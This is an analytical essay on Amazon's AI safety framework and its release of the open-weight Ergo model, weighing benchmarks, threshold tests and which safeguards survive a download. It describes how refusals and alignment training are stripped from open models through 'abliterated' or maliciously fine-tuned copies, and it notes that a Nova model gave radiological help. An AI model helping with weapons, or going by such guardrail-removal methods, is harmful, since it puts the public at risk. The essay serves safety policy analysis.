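In July 2026 a report said that Amazon was winding down Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. Premier is one of the two models for which Amazon appears to have published a full evaluation, so much of the public evidence about how the framework is used now concerns a model being wound down. Amazon had promised reports on further Nova models once they became generally available, but Omni launched in preview. If it never becomes generally available, that promise won't apply to it.

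Amazon can retire these models simply by switching them off, which ends customers' access. If the safety verdict on Premier was wrong, retiring it limits the harm to what people have already learned from it.

"We did go quiet for a little while without releasing any new models," DeSantis said at the Ergo launch, Khaleej Times reported. He said Amazon had needed time to retool. The company then built Ergo in about six months, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*.

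### Revisions of the framework

Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. It calls the text a "living document" that it will update as models and the science of testing develop. The February 2025 version seems to have still been current at the end of October 2025, when Amazon linked to the same file in its answers to the OECD. The January 2026 evaluation of Nova 2 Lite also used the original three thresholds.

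It is unclear whether Amazon has revised the text since then, or whether it has written a separate document for California's Senate Bill 53 or the European Union's code of practice, as OpenAI did. A document for the European code would have to cover harmful manipulation, which the 2025 text leaves out.

The release of Ergo is a good reason to revise the framework. Amazon wrote its safeguards mostly for models that it runs, and it set one threshold for each danger, whether it hosts the model or releases the weights. A model just below a threshold is much easier to manage when Amazon hosts it than when anyone can download it.

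### The call for "rigorous testing"

Amazon joined a public argument about AI safety in September 2026 by calling for "rigorous testing" and safeguards, according to a Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle published on 18 September as *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). This is consistent with what Amazon had accepted at Seoul and written into the framework.

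Few developers would object to rigorous testing, but they disagree about who should do it, how much of the results to publish and which result should stop a launch. The framework leaves Amazon a lot of freedom on these points, and "rigorous" is no more precise than the framework's "appropriate". Amazon released Ergo less than eleven weeks later, which gave it an early opportunity to show what it meant by "rigorous".

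### What Ergo is

Amazon launched Ergo at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. Amazon built the model for software engineering and for agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) says Ergo explores a problem, checks its own work and stops when it is done. In one demonstration, Ergo wrote a complete chess game from a 31-word prompt.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but uses about 55 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Mint describes the design, known as a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 256 small networks called experts. For each token, the model selects eight and adds one that it always uses. Ergo therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests. It handles only text and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

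(The page where Amazon offers the weights, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has an automatic label of 598 billion parameters. The label probably counts two compressed numbers as one.)

The default version stores each parameter in about half a byte, so the whole model takes up roughly 600 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external disk. According to Mint, running it requires at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, which are expensive data-centre equipment. Few amateurs could run Ergo at home, but they can rent access to it. By 3 December, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, including Amazon. The cheapest charged $2.70 per million tokens of output, so a thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $5.40, plus a little for the questions.

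The licence lets people run, modify and redistribute Ergo, including in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. But a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement if its group earns more than $20 million a year, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. Amazon could use those agreements to make these companies filter dangerous requests. That would be worth doing, though it wouldn't affect smaller hosts or people who run Ergo on their own hardware.

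### How capable it is

Ergo is one of the better open-weight models, but it trails the best closed ones on most tests. The table shows some of the scores Amazon published, where higher is better. Ergo's strongest open rival is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best closed model in each row is from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 is a previous-generation OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model | GPT-5.5 |
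|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 24.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 | 6.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |

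Amazon reports twelve benchmarks. Ergo has the best score of any open model on four, and Kimi leads on the other eight. Three of Ergo's four wins are on Amazon's private tests. A model can't have learned the answers to private tests in training, but nobody outside Amazon can check them, and Amazon may have built Ergo with similar tasks in mind.

There is less independent evidence. On AutomationBench-AA, which has a public leaderboard that Amazon doesn't run, Ergo scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave Ergo 38 on its general index and Kimi 46.6. Three public arenas that compare models had no scores for Ergo on launch day, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026). In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026),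 Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri says that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

Ergo still marks a big change for Amazon, because it beats OpenAI's and Anthropic's previous-generation flagship models on nearly all of these tests. Amazon could argue that Premier's weaker abilities made flaws in the testing less important, but that argument is weaker for Ergo.

### What Amazon has said about safety tests

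Amazon assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, according to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*. People who host the model themselves are responsible for securing it. Business Today reports no results from these assessments and doesn't mention the three Critical Capability Thresholds.

The three subjects belong more to Amazon's everyday responsible-AI work than to the framework. An assessment of harmful content could include questions about nerve agents, and one of agent behaviour could include hacking. But testing whether Ergo refuses a request for a nerve agent shows little about whether it could coach someone through making one. In an open model, that ability matters more than the refusals, because a user can remove them.

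None of this shows that Amazon skipped the threshold tests. Amazon told the OECD that it evaluates new frontier models before deployment. It would be hard to argue that Ergo is exempt, because Amazon calls it a "frontier" model and publishing the weights is public deployment by any reasonable definition. The framework therefore required Amazon to complete both a maximal capability evaluation and a safeguards evaluation before 1 December, and to publish some information about them in connection with the launch.

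Amazon might satisfy that promise with one sentence placing Ergo below all three thresholds. To judge the release, though, outsiders would also need to know whether the testers tried a version of Ergo with its refusals removed, how the model did on dangerous biology, and whether anyone outside Amazon checked the hacking results. Hacking is the danger closest to what Amazon designed Ergo to do, and Amazon named no outside reviewer for it in its evaluations of Premier and Nova 2 Lite.

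Timing also matters more for Ergo than it did for those models, whose full evaluations came out eight to ten weeks after release. A similar delay would put a paper on Ergo in late January or early February 2027. By then people could have made thousands of copies of the model, and it would be too late to act on any bad results in the paper.

### What survives a download

The framework's safeguards have very different effects once a model has left Amazon's servers. The last row of this table describes a power that isn't on the framework's list of safeguards but that Amazon has over any model it hosts.

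| Safeguard | When Amazon hosts Ergo | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Works | Works until someone trains the material back in |
| Alignment training | Works unless a user tricks the model | Works until someone removes it |
| Training to resist malicious fine-tuning | Amazon can also watch and stop the customer | May slow an attacker, who can try as often as they like |
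| Filters on prompts and answers | Amazon can run and update them | Missing unless the host adds its own |
| Fixing reported jailbreaks | Can protect every customer at once | Amazon can publish a corrected model, but old copies stay as they were |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Pointless after release | Pointless after release |
| Blocking a user or withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |

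Data review survives best, because nobody can unlock knowledge that a model never had, but for Ergo it is weakest against hacking. Amazon could remove laboratory protocols for pathogens without making the model a worse programmer, but it could hardly remove knowledge of software flaws. An engineer's assistant has to recognise a flaw to fix it, and an attacker can use the same skill to find a way in. International Business Times notes that Amazon hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't see what it removed.

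Alignment training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too, but it is easy to undo. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, says that fine-tuning an open model to misbehave takes little expertise or money. It cites thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are copies deliberately stripped of their guardrails. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Ergo's size makes retraining it more expensive, which would deter a beginner working alone. But only one skilled person needs to do it, because the licence allows them to redistribute modified copies. A copy made for weapons work would presumably break the acceptable use policy, but Amazon can't enforce the policy against someone it can't identify.

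Training a model to resist such changes would help a lot if it worked reliably. Özcan and colleagues mention tamper-resistant designs and "machine unlearning", which tries to erase selected knowledge from a finished model. They report other researchers' criticisms that these methods damage useful abilities or can be circumvented, but think it's too early to give up on them. The framework doesn't specify how much retraining Amazon's models can withstand, which was a minor omission for a hosted model but is one of the most useful figures Amazon could publish for Ergo.

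Without the filters, Amazon also loses its remedy for the radiological help that Nova 2 Lite gave. If Ergo gives the same help, Amazon can strengthen its filters on Bedrock, but the other eight providers would have to act themselves, and nobody could do this for a private copy.

Security of the weights still mattered before 1 December because a thief could have taken Ergo before Amazon had finished testing it. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon plans to train larger models. Security will matter again for any of those that the company keeps closed.

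### Why the threshold test carries nearly all the weight

With a hosted model, Amazon gets several chances to correct a mistake. In a hypothetical example, its testers wrongly place a model below the CBRN threshold, and 1,000 people then ask it for help with a weapon. If the filters stop 95% of them, 50 get an answer. Once Amazon learns of the problem and blocks the method they used to get past the filters, the number stops rising. With an open model, all 1,000 can get an answer, and the number keeps rising even after Amazon learns of its mistake. The same testing error therefore does at least twenty times as much harm with the open model.

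If a hosted model crosses a threshold, Amazon can add filters and test it again. For an open model, only safeguards built into the weights count, and Amazon could hardly say that refusals "appropriately mitigate" a weapons capability if anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Read fairly, the existing framework would therefore keep Amazon from publishing the weights of almost any model above the CBRN or cyber threshold, though Amazon could still offer the model on Bedrock.

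A lot then depends on how good one test is. Amazon would have to test Ergo as an attacker would use it, with the refusals trained out and the best available tools attached. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025, fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than other existing models. Tests like those of Premier and Nova 2 Lite would not be good enough, because refusals and filters could hide abilities that users of an open model can reach.

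The test result also has to stay valid for years. People will connect Ergo to better software and train it on new data, and this may make it more useful to an attacker than it was at launch. Amazon promises to retest a released model before making a major update, but other people can now make the updates. Both are good reasons to want a safety margin. The invented chemistry model with which 22% of beginners succeeded arguably falls just short of Amazon's threshold. It might be acceptable as a hosted model with strong filters, but Amazon would be unwise to publish its weights, since a modest improvement by someone else could push it over the threshold.

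The likely answer for Ergo differs by danger:

- **Automated AI research.** Ergo is probably well below this threshold. It scored 24.5 on machine learning tasks and 20.5 on Amazon's longest software tasks, far from what a replacement for human researchers would need.
- **Weapons.** The published benchmarks contain little evidence either way, because they mostly test coding and office work. Ergo can't look at a photograph of a failed experiment, which makes it a slightly worse laboratory coach, but a beginner can describe the problem in words.
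- **Hacking.** This is the danger to worry about most. Ergo is a strong programmer that can work for a long time without supervision. Neither skill proves that it can find valuable new flaws, but good scores on ordinary software tasks offer no reassurance.

At the same conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, was available on Bedrock to eligible customers, MarketBeat reports. OpenAI and Amazon can choose who uses that model, whereas Amazon has no such control over Ergo. GPT-6 Cyber is presumably much better at hacking than Ergo, so the difference in treatment may be reasonable, but only a hacking evaluation of Ergo could show that it is.

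### The argument over open weights

Amazon's main argument is that customers want control. A bank can run Ergo on its own computers and train it on its own records without sending them to an AI company. Business Today, citing TechCrunch, reports that Amazon talks about protecting a company's "context exhaust", meaning the prompts, code and data that an outside provider could learn from. Customers can also keep running an open model after its maker stops supporting it, which may matter to those who used Nova Premier.

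Another reason is competition with China, whose companies make most of the leading open models. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chips division, told Khaleej Times that there was "no American company with the reputation of Amazon" offering an open-weight model. Amazon also benefits commercially, because many Ergo users will rent its servers and chips to run the model.

Amazon's best answer on safety also depends on the Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available, and it beats Ergo on most of the published tests. An attacker who could already download Kimi would therefore gain little from Ergo. Most of the benefit would go to legitimate users, since businesses may have legal or political reasons to prefer an American model and criminals don't. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it rests on general benchmarks. Ergo could still be better than Kimi at finding flaws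 in software or at some branch of biology. Amazon would need to compare the two models in those areas, with the guardrails removed from both.

Özcan and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because it is "based on a moving target", which is much the same problem as risk creep. They also complain that developers decide alone, under their own frameworks and with no shared standard. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Amazon's framework is open to the same criticism, since its executives can publish a model's weights without anyone else's approval.

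Özcan and colleagues value the access that open models give to startups, teachers and governments, and they don't oppose open weights. They want stronger safeguards, better-prepared societies and agreed thresholds for open release. They also point out that independent researchers can study such models directly. This is a real gain in Amazon's case, because nobody outside the company could rerun the tests of Premier or check whether the filters had hidden any of the model's knowledge. With Ergo, a university laboratory that can pay for the hardware could remove the refusals, run its own trial with beginners and compare the result with Amazon's thresholds. If the laboratory found that Ergo had crossed a threshold, Amazon could withhold the weights of its next model but couldn't recall Ergo's.
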